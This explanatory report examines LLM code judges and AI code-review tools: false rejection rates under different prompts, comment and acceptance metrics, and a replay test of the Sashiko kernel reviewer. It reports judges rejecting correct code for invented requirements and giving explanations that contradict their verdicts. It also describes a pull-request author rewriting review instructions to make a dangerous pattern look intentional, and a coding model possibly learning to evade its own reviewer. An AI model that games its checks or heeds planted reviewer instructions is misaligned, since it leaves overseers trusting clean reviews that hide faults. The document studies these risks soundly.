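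Five models judged the programs under three prompts. The simplest required only a yes or no answer. The second also required a rationale, such as why the code did not meet the requirement. The third required both, plus corrected code if the answer was no. The table gives the HumanEval results for the three prompts in that order. The last column is calculated from the error rates, after the usual correction for rates of zero.

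| Judge | False rejections (%) | False approvals (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 2.4 → 0 → 0 | 2.6 → 2.5 → 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 | 2.6 → 2.6 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 | 2.0 → 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 | 1.8 → 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 | 0.8 → 0.4 → 0.5 |

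GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it wrongly rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs under the simplest prompt and 120 under the fullest, while its false approvals fell from four to none. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with the same error rates on HumanEval, but its false rejection rate rose by only ten percentage points.

All five models rejected more correct programs on all three benchmarks under the fullest prompt than under the simplest, but asking only for an explanation did not make every model stricter. With that request, Mistral Small made fewer false rejections and more false approvals on HumanEval and MBPP, and it became stricter only when it also had to supply a fix. Gemini's results barely changed when it was asked to explain.

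The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these figures, because rejection rates varied between runs. When the researchers ran the fullest prompt again to test a remedy, Claude wrongly rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 36% in the first run. Gemini rejected 25%, no more than under the simplest prompt. GPT-4o's rate under the simplest prompt was 48% in the 2025 experiment and 26% in 2026. The increase for GPT-4o is far larger than these variations, but the increase for Gemini is not.

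### What a rejection is worth

Half the programs in the benchmark were faulty, which makes rejections look more reliable than they would in most real pools. The next table applies GPT-4o's HumanEval error rates to that even split and to a pool in which 10% of programs are faulty, a figure assumed for illustration.

| Prompt | Approval rate, even split | Rejections that are right | Approval rate, 10% faulty | Rejections that are right |
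|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 38% | 79% | 67% | 29% |
| With explanation | 21% | 63% | 37% | 16% |
| With explanation and fix | 13% | 58% | 24% | 13% |

In a pool of 1,000 programs with 100 faulty ones, GPT-4o would reject 334 under the simplest prompt, 98 of them rightly. Under the fullest prompt it would reject about 758, 100 of them rightly. A developer would have to check more than 400 extra false rejections to catch two or three more faults. The fullest prompt is therefore better than the simplest only if a false approval is at least about 170 times as harmful as a false rejection. The simplest prompt is better than approving everything once a false approval is 2.4 times as harmful. Claude's rejections would be right 29% of the time under the simplest prompt and 23% under the fullest.

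GPT-4o's approvals were already reliable under the simplest prompt, where 99.6% of the programs it approved would be correct at a 10% fault rate. The fullest prompt seems to raise this to 100%, but the true false approval rate could be near 2%, since a judge that approves 1.8% of faulty programs has a 5% chance of approving none out of 164. The fullest prompt also makes GPT-4o approve far fewer correct programs, so an approval under it has a higher likelihood ratio than one under the simplest prompt only if the true false approval rate is below about 0.9%. The HumanEval results can't show whether it is. The MBPP results are more convincing, since GPT-4o approved none of about 500 faulty programs there when it had to explain its verdict.

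In the evenly split pool, each program starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether it is correct. Averaged over approvals and rejections, GPT-4o's verdicts removed 0.46 bits of that uncertainty under the simplest prompt but only 0.15 under the fullest.

### Threshold or discrimination

If being asked to explain had made the models examine the code more carefully, d′ should have risen. It rose slightly for Claude, from 2.6 to 2.7, fell for GPT-4o and Llama, and ended about where it started for Gemini and Mistral. These estimates are imprecise where a judge made few or no false approvals, but they show no general improvement in telling correct programs from faulty ones; the models mostly moved their threshold for approval.

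The order of the answer supports this reading, because the prompts placed the verdict first, then the explanation, then the fix. If the models kept to that order, the instruction to criticise would have changed their verdicts before they had written any criticism.

Longer analysis does not necessarily make a judge stricter. In the 2025 experiment, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that asked for more analysis but no fix. One had the model list every requirement and check the program against each. The other had it summarise what the program should do and what it actually did, then compare the two. Relative to the simplest prompt, approval of correct programs rose in 14 of 18 cases. GPT-4o's approval rate on HumanEval rose from 52% to 72% with the checklist and 85% with the comparison, but on MBPP the checklist lowered it from 64% to 48%. Because the test included no faulty programs, these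 gains could again reflect a shifted threshold, this time towards leniency.

Some of the false rejections may have been correct. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were correct but slow. One function that checks dates rejects 31 December 1999 because it lacks a pair of brackets, and the original tests don't catch the mistake. If GPT-4o had rejected all 15 solutions that give wrong results, its false rejection rate among the remaining 149 would be 19% under the simplest prompt and 70% under the fullest. Mislabelled programs could therefore explain about a third of the false rejections under the simplest prompt, but not the increase under the fullest.

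### The reasons models gave

The researchers sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given. Four kinds accounted for 87% of them:

| Reason given for rejecting a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The program violates a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| The program has a boundary error, such as "less than" where "at most" is needed | 13.2% |
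| The program violates a requirement that the model had misread | 11.7% |

The models rarely complained about style, speed or rounding. They claimed that the programs would give wrong results, often without naming an input that would cause one. Such a claim is easy to test when it comes with an input and an expected output. A reviewer's instructions could therefore require both, along with the sentence in the specification that the program violates, though the study did not test such an instruction.

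Chen and colleagues found a related error in their experiment with restaurant recommendations. Even when every customer review carried its restaurant's name, about half of the false rejections occurred because no review confirmed one of the customer's criteria. The models treated missing confirmation as evidence of a fault. For the model with the most false rejections overall, stated confidence did not help identify them, averaging 94.4 out of 100 for false rejections and 94.9 for correct approvals.

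A model's explanation of its verdict may not be what caused the verdict. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported its verdict. GPT-4o's own explanations contradicted its verdicts 61 times, and in 93% of these cases it rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. In most of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it approved a program and then described a fault in it.

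Even when GPT-4o was right to reject a program, it often gave the wrong diagnosis. In its explanations for rejecting faulty HumanEval programs, it described the symptom correctly 98% of the time but identified the type of bug only 59% of the time. Describing the symptom correctly is weak evidence of finding the bug, since "returns the wrong result" fits almost any bug. GPT-4o may have rejected some of these programs for an imaginary fault and missed the real one. A judge that finds fault with 73% of correct programs will also reject many faulty ones for imaginary faults, which raises its catch rate even if it has no skill at finding bugs.

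### Testing the proposed fix

The researchers' remedy, which they call a fix-guided verification filter, uses the model's own correction as evidence. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification. There are four outcomes:

- Both versions pass and behave alike. The fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to an approval.
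- The original passes and the fix fails. The model has broken a working program, and the filter again approves the original.
- The original fails and the fix passes. The rejection stands.
- Both fail. The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Across the five models, the filter lowered the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False approvals rose by up to 2.5 points.

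Comparing the filter with the fullest prompt overstates its benefit. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the filter gave 23.2% false rejections and 1.8% false approvals, close to the 26.2% and 2.4% that the simplest prompt gave without any tests. Claude's false rejections fell more, from 26.2% under the simplest prompt to 8.7% with the filter, though its false approvals rose from 2.4% to 3.1%.

The filter also has information that a reviewer often lacks. HumanEval's reference solutions pass all the benchmark's tests, and each faulty program fails at least one. Running those tests would therefore separate the two groups without a judge. In practice, the filter would depend much more on tests written by a model.

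Test suites written by language models also tend to reject correct programs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had language models write test suites from the HumanEval task descriptions, then ran the suites on programs known to be correct or wrong. Suites by four Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs and rejected at least 94% of wrong ones. Of 164 suites examined more closely, 70% ran normally but rejected the reference solution, because the model had worked out the wrong expected output or invented a requirement. The same models did far better when they only had to say whether a program was correct.

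Discarding every suite that rejects a known correct program lowered false rejections to 5% or less, but left at most 39% of the suites. Repairing the suites preserved more of them. The models had mostly chosen useful inputs but miscalculated the outputs, so the researchers replaced each wrong output with the reference solution's output. For one of the Qwen models, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. Both methods need a program already known to be correct. A team rewriting working code can use the old version, but a team reviewing a new feature usually has no such program.

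### Why these judges were strict

Differences between models do not alone explain why judges in other studies were lenient. GPT-4o was one of the lenient judges in Sun and colleagues' test of computer use, where it caught only 69% of failures. On HumanEval programs with the simplest prompt, it caught 97.6% of faulty programs but approved only 73.8% of correct ones. The two studies differ in the task, the prompt and the kind of fault. The code experiment varied the prompt on its own, but neither study isolated the effect of the task or the kind of fault, so these are only possible explanations.

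The prompt explains part of GPT-4o's strictness, since it rejected more correct programs with each added demand for criticism. But it rejected a quarter of the correct programs even when it only had to answer yes or no. Most of the judges of feedback on student programs approved nearly everything, even though they also had to look for mistakes and justify their verdicts.

The artificial bugs may explain the high catch rates. Each changes the result of a short function whose intended behaviour is fully described, so a judge may notice it more easily than a bug spread over several files. This would make false approvals rare but would not explain the false rejections, because the correct programs contain no planted bugs.

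The task may matter because its requirements can be vague. A description in ordinary language leaves some cases open, and a judge can fill them with its own requirements. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, studied code judgments that left much less room for added requirements. They gave 14 models 500 C programs and asked whether each had an exactly defined property, such as always terminating or never letting a number go outside its allowed range. Formal verification tools had established the answers, and half the programs violated the property.

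The judges in the C study were lenient. Most recognised over 90% of the sound programs, but four caught fewer than half of the violations. According to a language model's analysis, in 27% of the missed violations the judge had noticed the bug and then dismissed it. Qwen3-32B caught 90% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32% in those of 101 to 200 lines, while most models recognised sound programs about equally well at every length. HumanEval's bugs may therefore have been unusually easy to catch because its functions are short. The C study also used a different prompt, without step-by-step reasoning, so its results don't establish that the exact property made the judges lenient.

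The 2026 experiment used models that are now old, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. No one appears to have repeated the three-prompt comparison on their successors. The closest evidence comes from Bayer and colleagues' C study, in which Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 98.3% of sound programs and caught 92.0% of violations. In a pool with 10% faulty programs, about 86% of its rejections would be right, compared with 29% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. But it caught only 77.7% of violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines, and the researchers did not ask it to explain its verdicts or propose fixes.

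## How often commercial code-review tools comment, and what their silence means

The judges in these experiments had to give a verdict on every program, but commercial code-review tools usually just comment. They review pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer or an AI agent proposes to a shared program. Other people or tools examine the changes before the team merges them. On GitHub, a site where programmers host and discuss code, a human reviewer can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve. By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can only comment, so its reviews do not count towards the approvals that a project may require. Anthropic also leaves approval to people.

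A review without comments still works as an approval. The author has nothing to fix, and colleagues have less reason to read the change closely. Often none of them read it at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that automated agents do much of the reviewing for the rest. When a tool does the reviewing, its silence may be the only approval the change gets.

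Silence can also mean that the tool never read the code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular tool that skips any file matching patterns set by the project. Another of the 16 tools studied can be set to comment even when it finds no issues, which removes this ambiguity.

Since September 2026, Copilot has stated in every review whether it considers the change ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can let its approvals count towards a project's requirements, for the whole project or only for certain files, but this is off by default. The announcement gives no approval rate, so the closest published equivalent is the share of reviews without comments.

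### Published comment rates

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) reports that Copilot gave no feedback in 29% of reviews and gave feedback in the other 71%, averaging about 5.1 comments per review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives rates by pull request size, from the company's own use. Its tool found issues in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent.

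If silence counts as approval, the approval rates are 29% for Copilot, 16% and 69% for Anthropic's tool, and 64% for OpenAI's. These rates don't show which tool is strictest, because the companies measured different sets of code changes and a comment may only suggest a better variable name.

Figures from the second half of 2026 suggest that Copilot now comments less. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes three levels of effort: Lite, Balanced and Max. In GitHub's tests, Lite and Balanced left just over one finding per review, and Max left about two. If a finding is the same as a comment, this is a large drop from 5.1 per review. These averages don't show how often Copilot is silent, because a tool that leaves one finding in every review has the same average as a tool that leaves five findings in every fifth review and is silent in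 the other 80%.

Anthropic's figures may also describe an older product, since the company launched a new set of reviewing agents in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*).

### Size and authorship

Anthropic's two rates show how much an overall rate depends on the mix of small and large changes. If we ignore medium-sized changes, a team with 80% small and 20% large changes would see comments on 42% of them, while a team with equal numbers of each would see comments on 58% with the same tool.

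The meaning of silence depends on size too. The next table assumes fault rates and error rates that reproduce Anthropic's two comment rates, though many other combinations would too.

| | Under 50 lines | Over 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes (assumed) | 30% | 90% |
| Faulty changes that get a comment (assumed) | 80% | 90% |
| Sound changes that get a comment (assumed) | 10% | 30% |
| All changes that get a comment | 31% | 84% |
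| Faulty changes among those without a comment | 9% | 56% |

In this example, the tool is better at catching faulty changes when they are large, but more than half of the large changes it doesn't comment on are faulty because so few large changes were sound to begin with. If a team submitted equal numbers of small and large changes, 18% of those that drew no comment would be faulty. A developer who relied on that average would overestimate the risk in small changes and greatly underestimate it in large ones.

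The tool may miss more in large changes. It found more than one issue per 100 lines in the small changes and fewer than 0.75 per 100 lines in the large ones. This could be because large changes have fewer faults per line, for instance because they contain a lot of routine code, or because the tool catches a smaller share of the faults, as most judges did on longer programs in Bayer and colleagues' C study.

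A small change can still do a lot of harm. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken authentication. The tool flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

Whether a person or an AI wrote the code also complicates the comparison. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which popular projects accepted pull requests from coding agents less often than those from people. Another study it cites found the same for pull requests made with Claude Code, even compared with ones the same people wrote themselves in the same projects. A lower acceptance rate may mean a higher fault rate, though maintainers also turn down sound changes they don't want. The size of a pull request isn't a reliable guide to who wrote it, either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*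 (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones, and that much of this research uses the same dataset.

The catch rate may also depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, and it found a larger share of them in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Silence on a Codex-written change may therefore be weaker evidence that the change is sound, even if the two kinds of code are equally faulty.

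A tool's comment rate can also change because its owner changes which pull requests the tool reviews or how it reviews them. In August 2026, GitHub extended Copilot's reviews to very large pull requests and to more of those written by bots (GitHub, 2026). In October, Balanced became the default effort level, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). In November, GitHub introduced an Adaptive setting, which lets Copilot choose the level based on the complexity and risk of each change. Under that setting, silence on a documentation update may come from a Lite review, and silence on a change to login code from a Max review. Each review shows which level Copilot chose, so a team can keep separate records for each level.

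### When a comment is worth making

A tool's comment rate also depends on how sure it must be before it speaks up. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer's findings to maximise this quantity:

value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The saving is what the team gains by learning of a real fault before merging. Checking a comment takes effort whether or not the comment is correct. A false alarm does further harm, such as causing an unnecessary change or reducing trust in the tool.

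Suppose that finding a bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm worth another 20. If the reviewer is 60% sure of the bug, the comment is worth 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. If it is only 30% sure, the comment is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, and silence is better. The break-even point is

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (saving + cost of a false alarm)

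or 30/80, which is 37.5%. Without the cost of checking it would be 25%, and the rule would be the same as the general threshold rule for approving or rejecting. If the bug would cost ten hours to repair later, a comment is worthwhile at a probability of just 5%. If the problem is a spelling mistake that costs 5 minutes, a comment is a net loss even when it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a personal research notebook.

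Under this rule, a reviewer may find possible bugs and still stay silent. Suppose it finds three possible bugs of the 60-minute kind and estimates a 30% chance that each is real. None is worth a comment on its own, but if the three are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one is real. A developer who sees an empty review can't tell whether the reviewer found three possible bugs or none.

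OpenAI chose to have its deployed reviewer favour precision, the share of comments that are correct, and accepted a modestly lower catch rate. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, which then protects nobody. The reviewer must also infer what the author intended from incomplete specifications, which makes false alarms likely. GitHub, which says "Silence is better than noise," has the same preference.

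OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses to train models that write code. These checks aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider some over-sensitivity acceptable. No developer has to read each alarm, and the checks can use extra information about the task, so they need to infer less about what the code's author wanted. The researchers warn against using the same check for both training and code review. A model trained to pass an over-sensitive check may, for example, become too cautious or write in a stylised way that frustrates users.

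Instructions can move the reviewer between these two settings. OpenAI tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible, and the catch rate rose as precision fell. Teams can adjust this balance in their own projects, so the same tool may leave no comments at very different rates for two teams with similar code.

When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the project and run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Access to the project thus improves the ordering, while the instructions move the threshold. In Pogorelec's example from Copilot, one reviewing agent warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another agent dropped the warning after finding that a file outside the proposed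 change already handled this case.

### How developers respond to comments

Companies and researchers often judge these tools by what developers do with the comments. The results look contradictory:

| Tool | Result | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | 46% on Codex-written changes, 53% on human-written ones | The author changes the code | All comments |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Under 1% | Someone marks the finding as incorrect | All findings |
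| CodeRabbit | 36.4% accepted, 56.3% rejected | The developer's reply accepts or rejects the comment | Comments with a reply |
| Copilot | 72.9% | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | All comments |

The CodeRabbit figures come from *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026). CodeRabbit is a widely used commercial reviewer. The researchers collected 332,693 comments it made on 239 public projects from September 2023 to September 2025. They kept the 31,073 (9%) that had received a reply from a developer and used GPT-5.1 to sort the replies. Besides the comments that developers accepted or rejected, 7.3% led to a discussion among people.

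The 56.3% rejection rate among replies is probably too high for CodeRabbit's comments as a whole. Developers who disagree with a comment may be more likely to reply, since those who agree can just fix the code. The instructions to GPT-5.1 also made rejection the default for any reply that neither accepted the comment nor called in another person. The true rate can't be determined from the replies, because developers explicitly accepted only 3.4% of all comments and rejected 5.3%, while about 91% got no reply.

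Many of the rejected comments were correct. In 42.0% of rejections, the developer had knowingly chosen a simpler solution or preferred another style. Another 14.7% concerned problems already dealt with or outside the purpose of the change. The remaining 43.3%, or 7,570 comments, were false alarms. They made up 24% of the comments with a reply and 2.3% of all comments.

The last figure is the right comparison for Anthropic's "under 1%", because both count only explicit complaints. Anthropic's number leaves out false alarms that engineers ignore, so the true share of incorrect findings could be much higher. The two tools could therefore be much more similar than CodeRabbit's 56.3% and Anthropic's 1% suggest. Lin and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, so a two-year average understates CodeRabbit's acceptance rate at the end of the period.

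The Copilot figure in the table comes from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which studied 54,713 comments by three tools in public Python projects. The shares of comments marked as resolved for the other two tools, Cursor and Codex, were 67.2% and 54.8%. A discussion can be marked as resolved without any change to the code, so this measure can count dismissed comments as successes. It can also miss successes, since 114 of the 470 unresolved comments with replies that the researchers read had been accepted.

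These shares don't rank the tools by accuracy. About 88% of the resolved comments by Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which dealt more often with documentation or alternative approaches. A ready-made code suggestion was the best predictor of whether a comment was resolved. Sun, Kuang and colleagues likewise found that short comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes. Acceptance partly measures how easy a comment is to act on, and a developer may accept a harmless but unnecessary change because it takes one click.

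The meaning of "resolved" has changed as well. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot now closes its own comments when it judges that a later change has dealt with them. Since August, developers have also been able to give a reason for closing a comment. If they do so regularly, researchers will be able to tell which comments were fixed and which were dismissed.

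OpenAI's measure, whether the code was changed, is stricter, but it still depends on more than the reviewer's accuracy. The gap between 46% and 53% may mean that the reviewer makes more mistakes on Codex's code, that people care less about improving code they didn't write, or that they abandon such code more often.

### Why acceptance does not give the catch rate

All these measures are based on the comments a tool made, so they leave out the faults it missed. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 changes, 200 of them faulty. The first comments on 100 changes and is right about 75 of them. The second comments on 240 and is right about 180. If developers accept every correct comment and no others, both reviewers have an acceptance rate of 75%. But the first catches only 37.5% of the faulty changes, while the second catches 90%. Of the changes the first reviewer doesn't comment on,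 14% are faulty, compared with 2.6% for the second.

Even when the comment rate is also known, calculating the catch rate requires the number of faulty changes in the pool, including those the tool missed. The second reviewer correctly flags 18% of all changes, which is a catch rate of 90% if 20% of the changes are faulty, but 30% if 60% are.

Experiments can show whether the catch rate is improving. When GitHub replaced the single agent behind its Lite reviews with several, developers addressed 47% more comments on high-severity findings, 31% more on medium and 11% more on low. If developers were equally likely to act on a correct comment in both versions, the old version caught at most 68% (1/1.47) of the high-severity problems, and possibly far fewer, because the new one can't have caught more than 100%.

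Pogorelec reports GitHub's latest estimates, in which Lite caught 57% of issues, Balanced 61% and Max 67%. GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including external ones, but Max only on 30,000 reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so some of the difference between Max and the others may come from the different samples.

These percentages refer to single issues, while a silent review covers a whole change. Pogorelec also reports that 75% of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues. If Balanced makes one comment per review, it finds an average of 0.75 real issues per change. At a catch rate of 61%, the average change would contain about 1.23 issues, so Balanced would miss about 0.48 issues per change, or roughly one every two reviews.

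The share of silent reviews that miss an issue depends on how issues are distributed across changes. If issues are scattered at random and equally easy to find, 71% of changes contain at least one before review, as do 38% of the changes that Balanced passes without comment. Silence would then be useful evidence that a change has no issues, but far from proof. The 38% figure may be too high, because issues tend to cluster in large changes, which are more likely to get a comment. It would be too low if the catch rate is overestimated. It also counts minor issues as well as serious bugs.

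An overestimate is likely whenever nobody knows all the faults. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) announced a benchmark that reduces this problem by drawing its list of correct findings from several sources. GitHub used the benchmark's 219 pull requests in developing the new levels of effort. At a budget of $3 per review, the best arrangement with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and two models from different companies together caught 66.2%. The gain of only about five points suggests that the two models miss many of the same bugs.

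Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own test. They measured how many issues a new reviewer found out of those that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The test therefore left out any fault the earlier reviewer had missed. If the new reviewer found such a fault, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was real without further human checks. A better test uses bugs known independently of any reviewer, such as those found only after a team had merged the code.

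### Severity labels

A tool that comments on 71% of changes would be intolerable if every comment blocked the merge. Severity labels make frequent comments more practical, because a team can hold up a change only for serious problems and read the minor comments later. GitHub marks each Copilot comment as High, Medium or Low severity, and Anthropic's tool ranks the bugs it finds.

Severity labels give the reviewer two thresholds, one for mentioning a problem and a higher one for blocking. Suppose Copilot comments on 710 of 1,000 changes but gives a High label to only 60. A team that blocks only on High then approves 94% of changes, although only 29% of reviews are silent. If 15% of the changes have a serious fault, at least 9% of all changes will be approved with one, because the team blocks only 6%. The team would also need to know the catch rate for serious faults, because a tool that catches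 61% of all issues could catch most of the trivial ones and few of the dangerous ones.

Labels can give some of the information that a plain verdict leaves out, but only if they are accurate. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit labeled a supposed endless loop "Critical". The developer explained that the server controlled when to stop, so there was no problem.

A label can also combine two judgments, how harmful a fault would be and how likely it is to exist. Under OpenAI's rule, a reviewer should report a potentially disastrous fault even if the fault probably doesn't exist. Many High comments may therefore be false alarms that were still worth reporting, and a developer who learns to ignore them would miss the real faults among them. Stating the probability separately from the harm would make these comments easier to interpret.

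### The risk of trusting a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They intend the reviewer as one safeguard among several. They report fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer prevents some faults, but they give no figures.

Over-reliance can do a lot of harm even if the tool is good. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI tool each catch 60% of faulty changes, independently of each other. Together they catch 84%. If the person stops reading changes that the tool didn't comment on, the combined rate falls to 60% at most, which is no better than the person reviewing alone. Copilot's formal approvals make people more likely to skip those changes, and Meta has gone further with a system that approves some changes without any human reviewer.

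A pull request's author can also influence its review. Copilot follows instructions stored in the project, and it reads them from the version that contains the proposed changes. GitHub designed it this way so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. As a result, an author can change the instructions for the review of their own code, for example by describing a dangerous pattern as intentional. A team that relies on clean reviews should have a person check any change to the instruction files.

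OpenAI faces a related problem because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues in Codex-written and human-written changes, and they consider it similarly effective on both so far. The comparison would reveal a sharp drop in useful comments on Codex's code, but not whether the code had improved or the reviewer had stopped recognising its faults, since the reviewer would be silent more often in either case.

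## Testing a Linux kernel reviewer on bugs that humans missed

To count the faults a reviewer missed, you have to know what faults were there. One way to do this is to test the reviewer on old changes whose faults were discovered later. Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, did this with Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026), he reports that it found 53% of 1,000 bugs that human reviewers had missed.

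Kernel developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Other developers comment, and the maintainer of each part of the kernel, or subsystem, decides what to merge. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that review, rather than coding, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. When Sashiko launched in March 2026, it reviewed every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. Gushchin and his colleagues started from instructions written by Chris Mason, another kernel developer. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the code. Most major subsystems have since adopted the tool, according to Gushchin's abstract for the *new age tooling bof*, a session at the Linux networking conference Netdev.

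*Sashiko*, the Linux Foundation's documentation for the project, describes a review in eleven stages. In the first seven, the model examines the patch from one angle at a time: its purpose, whether the code matches its description, the order of execution, memory use, locking between parallel tasks, security, and hardware. The eighth stage merges duplicate concerns. In the ninth, the model compares the remaining concerns with those it dismissed and keeps only the ones that survive a check against the code. It then verifies these again, estimates their severity, and emails the patch's author. The early stages should raise the catch rate, and stages nine and ten should reduce false alarms.

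### Replaying old mistakes

When kernel developers fix a bug, they can add a "Fixes:" line naming the earlier change that caused it. Gushchin tested Sashiko on an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs with such a line. Sashiko caught 53.6% of them, according to the documentation, and the sampling error for 1,000 bugs is about three points either way. A couple of months earlier, the rate was in the low 30s. Gushchin doubts that any reviewer could reach 100%, because some bugs, such as certain build failures and slowdowns, are nearly impossible to spot by reading code.

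These were real bugs in production code, unlike the ones researchers planted in short HumanEval functions, where GPT-4o caught over 97%. The documentation describes Sashiko as "in some sense" above human level because human reviewers had missed these bugs. But the sample contains only bugs they missed, so they would score zero on it however good they were.

The replay measures what Sashiko would add to human review. Suppose human reviewers catch 70 of 100 faulty patches and merge the other 30. At a catch rate of 53%, Sashiko would catch about 16 of those 30, bringing the total to 86. This calculation holds whether or not Sashiko's errors are independent of the human reviewers' errors. However, the replay can't show how many of the 70 patches caught by humans Sashiko would also have caught, so it doesn't support replacing the human reviewers.

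The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. These may be subtler than the known ones, or sit in code that few people use, so Sashiko's catch rate for them could be much lower. The measured rate could also overstate how well Sashiko does on new patches if the team tuned its instructions on the same 1,000 bugs, or if the model had seen some of the fixes in training, though using recent bugs makes that less likely.

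### What silence is worth

Suppose 20% of patches contain a bug that will need a later fix, and Sashiko finds half of these bugs. Suppose it also raises false alarms on a certain share of patches, faulty or not. The table shows the result for 1,000 patches.

| Patches with a false alarm | Silent reviews | Faulty among silent | Reviews with comments | Of these, reviews that find the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
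| 10% | 810 | 11% | 190 | 53% |
| 30% | 630 | 11% | 370 | 27% |
| 60% | 360 | 11% | 640 | 16% |

Silence from the reviewer halves the odds that a patch is faulty, from 1:4 to 1:8. False alarms make silence rarer and comments less worth reading, but they don't make silence less reliable, as long as they are equally common on faulty and sound patches. If only 5% of patches were faulty, silence would lower the probability of a fault to 2.6%.

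Sashiko often reports findings. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, covers 406 sets of patches from the memory-management mailing list, which received 252 reviews with findings. If each set got one review, 38% of reviews had no findings.

For a short time in May 2026, Sashiko formally approved patches when it found no problems, by sending a "Reviewed-by" tag, the line a human reviewer uses to vouch for a patch. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) objected that only a person can make such a statement. Gushchin, who had wanted to save maintainers from looking up the result on Sashiko's website, suspended the tags and agreed to use a plain-text notice instead.

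In the same thread, Jani Nikula, a developer at Intel, pointed out that a maintainer can check a criticism but can't tell how rigorous a review was when the response is just "LGTM" (looks good to me). Human reviewers earn trust through their record, but the quality of Sashiko's reviews depends on the model and computing budget behind them. Gushchin put the average review at 3.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A smaller budget or another model could change the catch rate, and therefore how much a maintainer can infer from a review that finds nothing, but the notice would stay the same.

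### The missing clean patches

Gushchin has no comparable figure for false alarms, which he considers much harder to measure. He has asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits", meaning merged changes known to have no faults.

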